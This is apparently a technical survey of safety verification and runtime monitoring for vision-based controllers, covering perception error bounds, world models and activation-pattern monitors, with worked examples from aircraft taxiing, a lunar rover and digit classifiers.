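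To check that the generator could produce a wide enough range of images, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator could produce for the same state. The check showed that one candidate generator drew only the gaps between the dashes of the centreline, so a proof based on it would have omitted every image with a dash in view. However, the check cannot detect conditions that are missing from the training images. The team left other weather and times of day for future work, although afternoon shadows were among the causes of failure in Fremont and colleagues' simulations.

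In a generator of this kind, the inputs that vary the image have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell which conditions the proof covers. The stochastic world model that Akinwande and colleagues built for emergency braking is easier to interpret. For colour images, its only input besides the state is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof then covers every sun height in that range, even if the height jumps from one step to the next. Rain and fog are not inputs, so the proof does not cover them.

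The new model also reproduces the simulator's images more faithfully. Its similarity score on frames withheld from training was 0.82, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.49 for an earlier generator with 130 times as many parameters. But the complete result for all 10,000 cells of the braking benchmark used an older greyscale generator, which had the lowest score of the three, 0.45. With the new colour model, the team proved 4,677 cells safe, found failures in 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided, nearly all because the analysis had not yet reached them. The colour result also used a simpler perception network than the original benchmark, with an average distance error of 0.38 m instead of 0.17 m. For taxiing, the team built a camera model but did not verify the system with it.

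Geng, Li and colleagues use a model that produces exactly one image per state. Their reachable sets were 2 to 637 times smaller than those obtained with a generator that has free inputs. They suggest measuring how far real runs deviate from the model's runs and deriving a statistical bound from the results, which would help transfer the proof to the real system. Such a bound would again depend on real runs resembling the sampled ones.

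Geometry can replace the learned generator when the scene is simple. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) splits the picture into objects and describes how each one moves with the state. In its example of a two-link robot arm, the first link rotates about a fixed point, and the second rotates about the moving end of the first. Given a range of angles for the first link, such as 40 to 45 degrees, the method computes lower and upper limits for every pixel as linear functions of the angle. It then layers the objects into a full image and passes the limits through the controller and the equations of motion.

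The resulting sets are guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach, as long as the images follow these geometric rules. The team computed them for three standard simulated tasks with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. For the robot arm at the largest image size, bounding the image took about 26 seconds per step. The sets stayed useful for several steps but widened with time, especially for the angle of the second link. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs scenes that divide into objects, and that using it on real scenes would require a further guarantee connecting those scenes to the simulation.

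A bound from any of these models can fail when the real camera produces an image that the model cannot, for example because of skid marks, a parked vehicle or a dirty lens. Such an image does not necessarily cause a large error, but the proof no longer limits the error. A monitor for this kind of proof therefore has to recognise images that the model cannot produce.

### Testing a bound that the designers supply

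Lin and colleagues' RoVer-CoRe method takes the error bound as given. For each starting state, it calculates how close to failure the worst errors within the bound can bring the system. If the system always keeps some margin, the state is safe. If not, the calculation can return the sequence of errors that causes the failure.

When the controller is a short formula, RoVer-CoRe can find the worst error exactly at each state. For a neural-network controller, it bounds the commands the controller could give for any estimate within the error bound, then assumes the worst command in that range. This keeps the proof valid but can reject safe states.

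In the taxiing study, the proof failed once the bound covered 99.7% of the test errors. Lin and colleagues then kept that bound and varied the controller, and some settings made the aircraft safe again. A controller that responded too strongly to the estimated offset overcorrected when the estimate was wrong and drove the aircraft off the runway. One that responded too strongly to the estimated heading let the aircraft drift away from the centreline while it appeared to be aligned. Designers who cannot improve the network may therefore still be able to make the proof succeed by retuning the controller.

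Their other case is a lunar rover that drives at 1 m/s at night and estimates its position from camera images. In the dark, the assumed error bound grows by 0.1 m per second in each direction and by 0.02 radians per second in heading. Switching on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses energy. For each state, RoVer-CoRe computes how long the rover can safely drive in the dark, and the rover turns on its lights just before that time runs out. The team also ran 10,000 random simulations from each state, but these missed many unsafe states that the worst-case calculation found.

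In a simpler test with one obstacle, the region that could not be proved safe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large with NNV as with RoVer-CoRe. NNV is a widely used verification tool that approximates reachable sets with simple shapes. A designer who relied on it might wrongly conclude that a network was too inaccurate to use.

The proof allows any pattern of errors over time, whether they are independent or all in the same direction, as long as every error stays within the bound. A single error beyond the bound violates the proof's assumption. For the rover, the bound is an assumption about how fast the error grows, and if the estimate drifts faster than 0.1 m per second, the rover will keep its lights off for too long. A monitor for this kind of proof has to detect individual large errors, including those on familiar images.

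### Checking the model against the place of deployment

The methods so far do not account for the difference between the data used to estimate the bound and the environment where the system will operate. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) measures that difference and includes it in the guarantee. It replaces the single error bound with a table of how often each size of error occurs in each part of the state space.

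1. *Abstraction.* They divide the states and the errors into bins and count how often each error bin occurs in each state bin. Because the counts come from a limited sample, they replace each frequency with a confidence interval. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model in which every transition has a range of possible probabilities.
2. *Verification.* A program called a model checker finds the combination of probabilities within those ranges that is worst for safety. It returns a minimum probability of safe behaviour, 1 − β.
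3. *Validation.* They collect new runs in the intended environment and estimate the error frequencies there. The output is the probability, 1 − γ, that the new frequencies lie within the intervals of the original model.

The validation step uses Bayesian statistics to work out how plausible each possible set of the unknown frequencies is. It starts from a neutral assumption and updates it with new data. In one of the paper's examples, the data are 28 new estimates from a single state bin, which fall into four error bins with counts of 3, 7, 11 and 7. The program then draws many sets of frequencies at random according to their plausibility and records what share of them fits inside the model's intervals.

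The combined guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system behaves safely in its new environment with probability at least 1 − β. Wider intervals raise the confidence because a new environment is more likely to fit the model, but they lower the proven probability of safety because the model checker's analysis must cover worse cases.

Peper and colleagues tried this on a simulated agent that travels to a target whose position it can estimate only roughly. They proved that the agent succeeds at least 69% of the time from its usual starting point. For validation, they collected 1,000 runs in each of several environments. Four datasets from the original environment gave a confidence of 0.65 to 0.78. Ten environments with a large constant error in the estimates gave a confidence of zero, and in those the agent succeeded in 2.5% to 50.5% of runs.

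The separation is clear, but the comparison left out environments with smaller constant errors because the team could not establish whether they belonged inside or outside the model. A monitor would encounter such gradual changes in practice. The proven probability also depends heavily on bin size. In a separate comparison, halving the bin width raised it from 3.6% to 99.98%. For Mountain Car, the reported proofs start from states where the car is already well up the hill and moving at or near full speed.

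Another weak point is how to combine the confidence values of hundreds of state bins. Peper and colleagues state their theorem for their most conservative measure, the lowest value of any bin. In the experiments they used the median, because bins with little data gave very low values even when the rest of the model fitted well. The median can be high even when the model fits poorly in almost half the bins, and those could include the states closest to an accident.

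The guarantee would also fail if the environment changed after the validation runs, or if errors persisted in a way the model does not allow. The model samples the outside conditions independently at every step, but fog or a low sun can distort every image in a run in the same direction. A monitor would have to detect both a change in how often errors occur and a long series of similar errors. It cannot repeat the validation step while the aircraft taxis, because that step needs the true position for every image.

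## Activation-pattern monitors: recording which neuron behaviour is familiar

Before deployment, the designers of an activation-pattern monitor run the trained network on its training images again and record which neurons respond to each one. In operation, the monitor checks whether the current image produces a recorded response, which it can do without knowing the true position. If the response is not on record, the network may be extrapolating beyond what it learned, and the designers treat its output as less reliable.

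*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) introduced the method for classifiers, networks that assign each image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as types of traffic sign. A perception network used for control usually outputs a distance or an angle instead, so the method needs some changes before it can be used on a taxiing aircraft.

### Recording the patterns of correct decisions

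A neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. In many vision networks, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) then passes a positive sum on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A neuron is on if its sum is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern of a layer lists these states as a string of ones and zeros.

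The method has four steps.

1. The designers choose a layer near the output, where neurons tend to respond to high-level features of the scene instead of individual pixels.
2. They run the network on every training image. If it classifies the image correctly, they add the layer's activation pattern to the set for that class.
3. They enlarge each set to include every pattern within Hamming distance γ of a stored one. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of positions in which they differ. The enlarged set is the comfort zone for that class.
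4. In operation, the monitor takes the class that the network has chosen and looks for the current pattern in that class's comfort zone. If the pattern is missing, it raises an alarm.

Suppose the chosen layer has only three neurons and the training data contain one correctly classified image of a stop sign. The neurons' sums for this image are −0.4, −0.05 and 0.7. Only the third neuron is on, so the stored pattern is 001. The comfort zone then depends on γ:

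| γ | Patterns accepted as a stop sign |
|---|---|
| 0 | 001 |
| 1 | 001, 000, 011, 101 |
| 2 | all except 110 |
| 3 | all eight |

With γ = 1, the monitor raises no alarm if the network reports a stop sign and the pattern is 011, which differs from 001 only in the second position. A pattern of 111 differs in two positions and raises an alarm. With γ = 3, the monitor can never raise an alarm. Real layers have far more possible patterns, so their comfort zones can grow without including every pattern. In a layer of 40 neurons, γ = 2 adds up to 820 patterns for each stored one, out of about 1.1 trillion possible patterns.

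If γ is too small, many ordinary images cause alarms, and if it is too large, the monitor accepts almost anything. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka choose γ using a validation set of labelled images, which should resemble the images seen in operation. They raise γ in steps until an alarm is likely to coincide with a misclassification. In their traffic-sign experiment, which monitored only the stop-sign class, the share of validation images outside the comfort zone was 32.9% at γ = 0, 15.0% at γ = 1, 7.1% at γ = 2 and 4.6% at γ = 3. The network misclassified 3.3% of its validation images.

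### Storing patterns in a decision diagram

A comfort zone can contain too many patterns to list. A binary decision diagram stores the set as a flow chart. Each node tests whether a particular neuron is on, and the result leads to another node or to "accept" or "reject". If two branches have the same remaining tests and outcomes, they share the nodes for those tests, so a small diagram can represent a very large set.

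For the single pattern 001, the diagram has three nodes, one per neuron. The comfort zone for γ = 1 contains four patterns, but its diagram needs only one more node. If neuron 1 is on, neuron 2 must be off and neuron 3 must be on. If neuron 1 is off, the diagram accepts the pattern without checking neuron 3 when neuron 2 is also off. If neuron 2 is on, neuron 3 must be on too. Both branches from neuron 1 share the same node for neuron 3.

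The set is also simple to enlarge, because diagram software has a standard operation that removes the condition on one neuron. Applying it to each neuron of 001 in turn gives -01, 0-1 and 00-, where a dash means either state is acceptable. Together these contain exactly the four patterns for γ = 1, and repeating the process on the enlarged set increases γ by one each time. A lookup checks each neuron at most once, so its time grows only in proportion to the number of monitored neurons, however many patterns the set contains.

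The diagram can become too large. Its size depends on the order in which it tests the neurons, and *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) points out that finding the best order is NP-complete. In practice, the limit is about 200 variables, or 200 neurons if each neuron takes one variable.

For larger layers, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka monitor only the neurons that most influence the decision. They compute each neuron's gradient, which measures how much the score of a class changes when the neuron's output changes slightly, and keep the neurons with the largest gradients, positive or negative. In the last layer before the output, the gradient is usually the weight that connects the neuron to the class score.

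Monitoring only some of a layer's neurons makes the monitor smaller but also coarser. The traffic-sign monitor used 21 of the 84 neurons in its layer. The other 63 could be in any state without affecting the monitor's result, so each accepted pattern of 21 neurons represented 2^63 patterns of the full layer.

According to the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, a later design by Olber and colleagues replaces the diagram with an array of patterns stored on a graphics processor. The processor compares the current pattern with all the stored ones in parallel and counts the positions that differ. This takes more memory and computation, but the monitor is no longer limited to about 200 neurons.

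### Storing ranges of activation values

An on-off pattern records whether a neuron responded but not how strongly. In *Outside the Box* (2020), Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling store the range of each neuron's values instead. If a neuron's training values run from 0.1 to 0.6, a value of 0.9 raises an alarm. The ranges of all monitored neurons form a box with one dimension per neuron.

A single box can include large regions that contain no training data. Suppose two neurons have values of (0.8, 0) for some training images and (0, 0.8) for the others. The smallest box around both groups also contains (0.8, 0.8), although no training image made both neurons respond strongly. The original method therefore groups the training images of each class into clusters with similar neuron values and fits one box to each cluster. In operation, the current neuron values must lie in at least one of the boxes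 for the predicted class.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no decision with a score. For each box, the monitor counts how many values lie outside their ranges, and the lowest count is the score. The designers can then choose how many deviations to tolerate, much as they choose γ for on-off patterns.

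Yahiaoui and colleagues also extend boxes to convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. These layers produce a value for every filter at every position, and a small movement of an object changes many of those values. They therefore summarise each filter's responses by their minimum, their maximum and the fraction of positions where the response is positive. These summaries discard the positions, so they depend less on where an object appears. That is useful for recognising a traffic sign, but a taxiing network has to measure the sideways position of a centreline.

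*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) describes another variant, which records incorrect classifications as well as correct ones, so a new image can match a known kind of mistake.

Using several bits per neuron is a compromise between on-off patterns and ranges. With two bits, three thresholds divide a neuron's values into four intervals, coded 00, 01, 10 and 11 from lowest to highest. The monitor stores combinations of these intervals, so it records both the approximate strength of each response and which responses occurred together. However, this doubles the number of diagram variables, so a limit of 200 variables allows only 100 neurons. The Hamming distance also no longer reflects how far apart the intervals are. Moving from the second interval to the third changes both bits (01 to 10), while moving from the first to the third changes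 only one (00 to 10).

Boxes are sensitive to outliers, since one unusual training image can stretch a range. In *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues instead fit a bell curve to each neuron's values and accept an interval around the mean, a few standard deviations wide. They report better results than with interval-based monitors. If each interval extends two standard deviations either side of the mean, about 4.6% of normally distributed values lie outside it, so an ordinary image would put about nine of 200 neurons outside their intervals. The monitor therefore raises an alarm only if more than a threshold number of neurons are outside. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) later combined Gaussian intervals with boxes.

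Real activation values need not follow a bell curve, so the tutorial by Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan recommends Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. To guarantee that at most 0.3% of values lie outside the interval, it has to extend about 18 standard deviations either side of the mean, instead of three for a bell curve. Such a wide interval would rarely cause a false alarm, but it would also accept very unusual values.

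### Widening the set to absorb small disturbances

A small change in an image can alter its activation pattern. In the stop-sign example, the second neuron's sum was −0.05, so slightly brighter light might turn it on. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2021) reports that such changes made a monitor on a laboratory race track raise too many false alarms. Enlarging the accepted set with validation images did not solve the problem. Cheng considers a false-alarm rate of around 1% unacceptable for autonomous driving.

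Cheng's solution is to calculate, for each training image, ranges that contain every response a small disturbance could cause. The designers choose a limit Δ on how much any pixel may change. From the resulting pixel ranges, an algorithm computes lower and upper bounds for each neuron in the first layer, then uses those to bound the next layer, and so on up to the monitored one. The final ranges are certain to contain every possible value, though they may be wider than necessary.

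Suppose the calculation for the stop-sign image gives these ranges:

| Neuron | Original sum | Range under disturbance | Stored state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.6 to −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.05 | −0.2 to 0.1 | either |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 1 |

The monitor stores 0-1, which means 001 and 011. A Hamming distance of 1 would also add 000 and 101, which no disturbance within the limit can produce from this image. A decision diagram represents the dash simply by omitting the test on neuron 2. The same calculation works for boxes, which must enclose the whole range for every training image, and for multi-bit codes, which must include every interval the range touches.

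This prevents one kind of false alarm, because the monitor is guaranteed to raise no alarm if every pixel of a new image is within Δ of the corresponding pixel in some training image. The guarantee does not cover a slight shift of the camera, which can change individual pixels by far more than Δ even though the scene looks the same. Designers can also apply the disturbance at a later layer, where Δ limits the change in neuron values instead of pixels.

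Cheng tested the idea on a network that produces waypoints (points for the vehicle to steer towards) from images of the race track. The best standard monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of images. Allowing for disturbances reduced this to 0.125%, and the monitor still detected darkness, construction sites and ice on the track about as well. At ten images a second, the standard monitor would average one false alarm every 16 seconds and the improved one every 80 seconds, so even the improved monitor could not hand over control at every alarm. Some of the other monitors raised no false alarms, but they also gave few warnings when conditions had changed.

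### Memory, speed and coarseness

The choice of record determines how much memory the monitor needs and how quickly it can check an image. The table gives rough figures for both, for 200 monitored neurons and 50,000 training images, assuming that every image has a different pattern and each stored number takes four bytes. The last row describes a nearest-neighbour monitor, which stores the neuron values for every training image and measures the distance from the current values to the closest stored set.

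| Record | Memory | Work per image |
|---|---|---|
| On-off patterns in a diagram | depends on the patterns and the order of neurons | at most 200 yes-or-no questions |
| On-off patterns in an array | 1.25 MB | comparison with 50,000 patterns |
| One box, or one set of Gaussian intervals | 1.6 kB | 400 comparisons of numbers |
| 100 boxes | 160 kB | up to 40,000 comparisons of numbers |
| All training values | 40 MB | up to 50,000 distance calculations |

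Boxes need the fewest computing resources and are the easiest to update, because a new training image can only widen the ranges. Using more clusters takes more resources. Yahiaoui and colleagues set the number of boxes for each class to the square root of its number of training images, which gives about 70 boxes for a class with 5,000 images.

On-off patterns and boxes miss different kinds of unfamiliar behaviour. In the example of two neurons that never respond strongly together, the stored on-off patterns are 10 and 01. With γ = 0, the on-off monitor rejects 11, although a single box would accept it. But if the first neuron's value rises from 0.8 to 50 while the second stays off, the pattern is still 10, so the on-off monitor raises no alarm, whereas the box monitor would.

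### What an alarm proves

With on-off patterns, an alarm proves that the current pattern differs in more than γ monitored positions from every pattern recorded for the predicted class. With boxes, an alarm proves that the current values lie outside every box for that class. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka call such an alarm "always genuine" and argue that this certainty makes the monitor easier to certify than one based on probabilities, because road conditions are likely to differ from any test set.

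An alarm does not prove that the network is wrong, since the network may handle an unfamiliar image well. It also does not prove that the image is new. The original method leaves misclassified training images out of the record, so one of those images could raise an alarm. A Gaussian monitor gives a weaker guarantee because its intervals exclude some training values by design. Its alarm proves only that too many values lie outside their intervals, which may also have been true of a training image.

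If the monitor raises no alarm, this shows only that the stored set contains the current pattern. Many different images can produce the same pattern, and some accepted patterns never occurred in training but were added when the designers enlarged the set. Boxes have a similar limitation. Yahiaoui and colleagues show that if n of the monitored values in a fully connected ReLU network can be either positive or negative within a box, the images that the box accepts can form up to 2^n separate regions. Some of those regions may contain no training image.

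The safety proof for the simplified aircraft needs a guarantee that the monitor will raise an alarm whenever the perception error exceeds 1 m. The comfort zone cannot provide this guarantee, because membership does not indicate the size of the error.

### When the network reports a distance

For a classifier, the monitor checks whether the neurons' activation pattern falls within the comfort zone for the class the network predicts. If the network predicts a stop sign but the pattern occurred only with speed-limit signs, the monitor raises an alarm. A network that outputs the aircraft's offset from the centreline does not predict a class, so its monitor cannot select a comfort zone this way.

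The simplest solution is to use a single set for all training images. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) did this for a network developed by Audi that computes a car's next waypoint and orientation. They recorded the minimum and maximum value of each neuron in a layer near the output, using images from a stretch of German motorway. But such a set accepts any familiar response in any situation. If the aircraft is 5 m right of the centreline but the neurons respond as they usually do on the centreline, the monitor raises no alarm.

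Designers could instead divide the estimates into ranges, for example 1 m wide, and keep a separate set of patterns for each. The monitor would then check whether the neurons respond as they did for training images with similar estimates. However, each set would be built from fewer images, and the check would be weak because the network computes its estimate from the same neurons the monitor observes. If they respond as though the aircraft were on the centreline, the estimate will be close to zero and the two will agree.

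The rule for choosing training images also has to change, because a distance estimate is almost never exactly right. Designers can keep only the images on which the perception error was within the bound that the safety proof assumes, or only those on which the estimate satisfied the perception contract. They can choose γ similarly, by checking how often an alarm on validation images coincides with an error beyond the bound.

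For numerical outputs, boxes work better than on-off patterns because they limit how large each neuron's value can be. Suppose that when only the third neuron is on, the network multiplies its value by 3 to get the offset in metres. The pattern 001 then allows any positive offset, since the neuron's value could be 0.1 or 10. If a box limits the value to between 0.1 and 0.6, the estimate must be between 0.3 and 1.8 m.

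Cheng, Huang and colleagues use this property to prove facts about the network's output. A verifier covers every combination of values in the box but analyses only the layers between the box and the output, so it doesn't have to deal with the images or most of the network. In operation, the monitor checks that the values are still in the box. If it raises no alarm, the proof applies and the proven facts about the output are guaranteed to hold.

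The team proved, for example, that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on in that situation, and suspected a fault in the network. Simple ranges were often too coarse for a useful proof, so in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between the values of neighbouring neurons. If two neurons always had nearly equal values in training, these bounds exclude combinations in which one is high and the other low.

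The weak point is the condition that the road bends to the right. No formula defines this in terms of pixels, so the team trained a second network to recognise it from the same neurons, and the proof assumes that this network is always correct. The proof therefore relates the output to the second network's classification of the road, not to the road itself, so it cannot establish that the perception error stays within a bound.

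A monitor can also do without classes by grouping training images by their activation patterns. Yahiaoui and colleagues illustrate this with a small regression network (one that outputs a number) trained to compute a function of two variables. They sort the training points into 30 clusters with similar on-off patterns and fit a box to each cluster. The example shows how the accepted regions follow the network's internal structure, but it does not test whether the monitor detects errors. Their benchmark experiments all use image classifiers.

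*Progress Probes P^2* (2026) monitors robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A linear formula estimates the robot's progress on its task from the model's activations, and the monitor compares this estimate with the progress expected by that time. Designers can fit the formula using only successful runs. The monitor adds little computation because the model already produces the activations. The comparison can show that a task is going badly, but it does not measure the error in a position estimate.

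### Object detectors and trained monitors

An object detector, which finds and outlines the objects in a scene, may produce no output for a pedestrian it misses, so the monitor has nothing to compare with a stored set. Researchers have nevertheless adapted classifier monitors to detectors. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues extended one such method in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, and *BAM* (2024) applies boxes without retraining the detector or changing its structure.

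The advice to monitor a layer near the output is also doubtful for object detectors. Layers near the output keep mainly the information that the network needs for its task. In the Audi study, a second network that read those neurons did little better than chance at telling whether there was traffic in the adjacent lanes. *Run-Time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz et al., 2024) combines activation patterns from several layers of a detector. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) found that early and middle layers were the most informative for a detector that reads laser scans, and that adding a layer closer to the output made their best monitor worse. For image classifiers, Yahiaoui and colleagues found that adding earlier layers helped detect images very different from the training data, up to a point, but gave little or no benefit for more similar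 images.

TRIM summarises the responses of each filter with five statistics, such as their mean and maximum, rather than storing a set of familiar patterns. It passes the summaries from several successive scans to a small network, which the designers train on labelled scans to predict whether the detector has missed an object. Using four scans instead of one improved the predictions slightly, but to catch 95% of the scans with a missed object, the best version would also raise alarms on 76% of the scans without one. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as an additional signal that takes little computation, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

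These monitors require little computation. Computing the statistics takes less than a millisecond on a high-end graphics processor, and the small network needs 0.159 ms on an ordinary processor. The trained monitor in *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) takes 15 ms per image, including 13 ms to extract features from the activations, and its parameters occupy 5.2 MB. Both monitors are fast enough for a system that processes ten images a second.

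A trained monitor can learn which responses tend to accompany errors, whereas a comfort zone records only which responses are familiar. But a trained monitor's alarm lacks the exact meaning of a comfort zone's, because it is a prediction by another neural network, which can itself be wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

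## Confident errors that the monitor accepts as familiar

A network can be wrong about an image that closely resembles its training data. Its neurons then respond much as they did in training, so the comfort zone contains the resulting pattern and the monitor raises no alarm. The earliest published results on activation patterns can be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Misses in the first digit experiment

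Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka tested their monitor on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a network that misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. For each value of γ, they published the percentage of images that raised an alarm and the percentage of those images that the network had misclassified. They did not publish the number of misclassified images that raised no alarm, but readers can calculate it if they know the size of the image set. The standard MNIST test set has 10,000 images, and at that size every published percentage corresponds to a whole number of images. For example, an alarm rate of 7.66% is 766 images, and the 10.70% of those that were misclassified is 82 images.

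The network therefore made 119 errors. All the counts below come from the percentages in this way. A false alarm here is an alarm on a correctly classified digit.

| γ | Alarms | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 37 | 684 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 75 | 157 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 100 | 41 |

Enlarging the comfort zone removed 94% of the false alarms, but the share of errors missed rose from 31% to 84%. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka highlighted γ = 2, where the monitor raised no alarm on 99.4% of images and nearly a third of its alarms coincided with an error. Safety depends more on the images that raise no alarm. The network misclassified about 1.0% of those at γ = 2, compared with 1.19% of all images, so the absence of an alarm was hardly any evidence that an answer was right.

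The traffic-sign results look better. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of 240 images, in which false alarms fell from 71 at γ = 0 to 5 at γ = 3, while errors caught fell only from 8 to 6. The number of errors the monitor missed cannot be calculated because the published results do not give the total number of errors for the stop-sign class.

### Identical activations, identical verdicts

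Some misses are unavoidable for any monitor that reads only one layer. If no connection bypasses that layer, the network computes its estimate from the layer's values alone, and the monitor bases its verdict on those values and the estimate. Two scenes that produce the same values therefore get the same estimate and the same verdict, whether the monitor uses on-off patterns, boxes, Gaussian intervals or distances to stored values.

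In the taxiing example, the perception contract allows estimates from 2p − 6 to 2p + 6 when the true offset is p. This range is 2 to 14 m at 4 m right of the centreline and −14 to −2 m at 4 m left. The two ranges do not overlap, so if a scene at each offset produces the same activations, the network gives both scenes the same estimate and violates the contract in at least one of them.

Suppose the estimate is 3 m. This complies with the contract when the aircraft is 4 m to the right. When the aircraft is 4 m to the left, the controller steers it another 1.5 m left, and it leaves the 5 m band even without wind. If the monitor raises no alarm for this estimate, it misses the violation on the left. If it raises one, the alarm is false when the aircraft is on the right. Adjusting the comfort zone only changes which of these two mistakes the monitor makes.

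The same conflict can arise between any two positions more than 6 m apart, because their acceptable ranges don't overlap. Under the stricter rule that the perception error must stay within 1 m, it can arise between any two positions more than 2 m apart.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) defines a model metamer as an image that differs in content from a reference image but produces the same activations at a chosen layer. An algorithm makes one by adjusting an image step by step until the activations match. People cannot recognise what metamers show when they are made from late layers of a single network. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) reports that, across several tasks and types of network, networks can be similarly insensitive to changes that alter what an image means.

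These constructed images prove that a late layer discards information about the scene, but they don't show how often two ordinary taxiway images produce the same activations. Exact matches are probably rare, but monitors that use boxes or on-off patterns can give two images the same verdict even when their activations differ.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Activation-pattern monitors are usually classed as out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs unlike the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that designers should instead judge a monitor by how well it rejects wrong outputs, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. A network may classify an unfamiliar image correctly, in which case an alarm is needless. It may also misclassify a familiar image, and an out-of-distribution detector that works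 as intended will then accept the error.

It is also hard to define which inputs count as familiar. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images in steps, the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. There is no obvious step at which the images stop being familiar. But at least in testing, where the true label is available, it is clear whether an output is wrong.

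To find out how much a better detector could help, one study simulated a perfect one, which always distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The tests used two types of network and combined familiar images with 27 sets of unfamiliar ones. Even when the unfamiliar images showed entirely new kinds of object, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

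The 7% figure depends on the mix of images. A classifier is always wrong about an object outside its list of classes, so most of the errors were on new objects, and the detector caught all of those. In a period of operation with no unfamiliar images, a perfect out-of-distribution detector would catch no errors.

How well a monitor recognises unfamiliar inputs is also a poor guide to how well it catches errors. Guérin and colleagues ranked six monitors on both tasks, and the rankings differed. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) similarly found that, on medical images, detectors that used the network's internal features were better at recognising unfamiliar inputs, while those that used the network's confidence in its answer were better at detecting failures.

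### How an error comes to look familiar

Many of the errors that monitors miss occur on ordinary images. In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) set their monitors to raise an alarm on 10% of correctly classified images, then counted alarms on misclassified images from the same source. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, an earlier Gaussian monitor flagged 10.8% of the errors, when random alarms would have flagged about 10%. Fitting the Gaussian intervals to separate clusters of activations raised the figure to 21.7%. On traffic signs, the two designs flagged 41.1% and 49.9% of the errors, respectively.

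A new object can also activate the features of a known one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Dogs share the features that distinguish cats from vehicles, so the activations for cats and dogs overlapped heavily. A standard distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537, where guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen dog a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen familiar image.

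The network's confidence is not a reliable safeguard in such cases. In their tutorial, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan showed 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network that recognises digits, and the network assigned about 4,000 of them to a digit with a probability of at least 0.95.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, offer an explanation. Training encourages a network to discard whatever does not help with its task. If every training image is an X-ray, recognising that an image is an X-ray does not help to identify the disease. They prove that a network trained on a single kind of scene, and compressed as far as its task allows, keeps no information about the features that all the scenes share. Real networks are compressed less than this, so the loss is usually partial. By the same reasoning, training does little to make a taxiing network learn what distinguishes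 a painted centreline from a straight seam of tar. The network might report the seam's position as the centreline's, with activations typical of a centreline.

Some images are ambiguous. A carelessly written digit may be a 4 or a 9, and the network's response will be familiar whichever the writer intended. A network that outputs a number can be wrong in both cases. Suppose that similar-looking images of a taxiway intersection came equally often from 4 m left and 4 m right of the centreline. A network that minimises its average squared error would report the midpoint, zero, which the contract rejects at both positions. An alarm on an ambiguous image is therefore useful in a monitor meant to catch errors, although Li, Lu and colleagues criticise confidence-based detectors for flagging such images when they are familiar.

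Wrong labels in the training data can cause the comfort zone to include activations from wrong estimates. The designers leave out images on which the network was wrong, but they identify these images by comparing its output with the label. If a misaligned instrument shifted the recorded positions by 3 m during some of the training runs, the network may learn to reproduce the shift. Its errors then appear small, and the designers record its activations as those of good estimates. In operation, its estimates in similar surroundings are 3 m off and raise no alarm. Validation data from the same instrument would not reveal the fault.

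An attacker can also create a familiar-looking error by altering an image or a scene so that the output is wrong while the activations stay close to those seen in training. Tests on natural images are a poor measure of this risk, because the attacker can search for the cases that the monitor misses.

### Recent tests on wrong outputs

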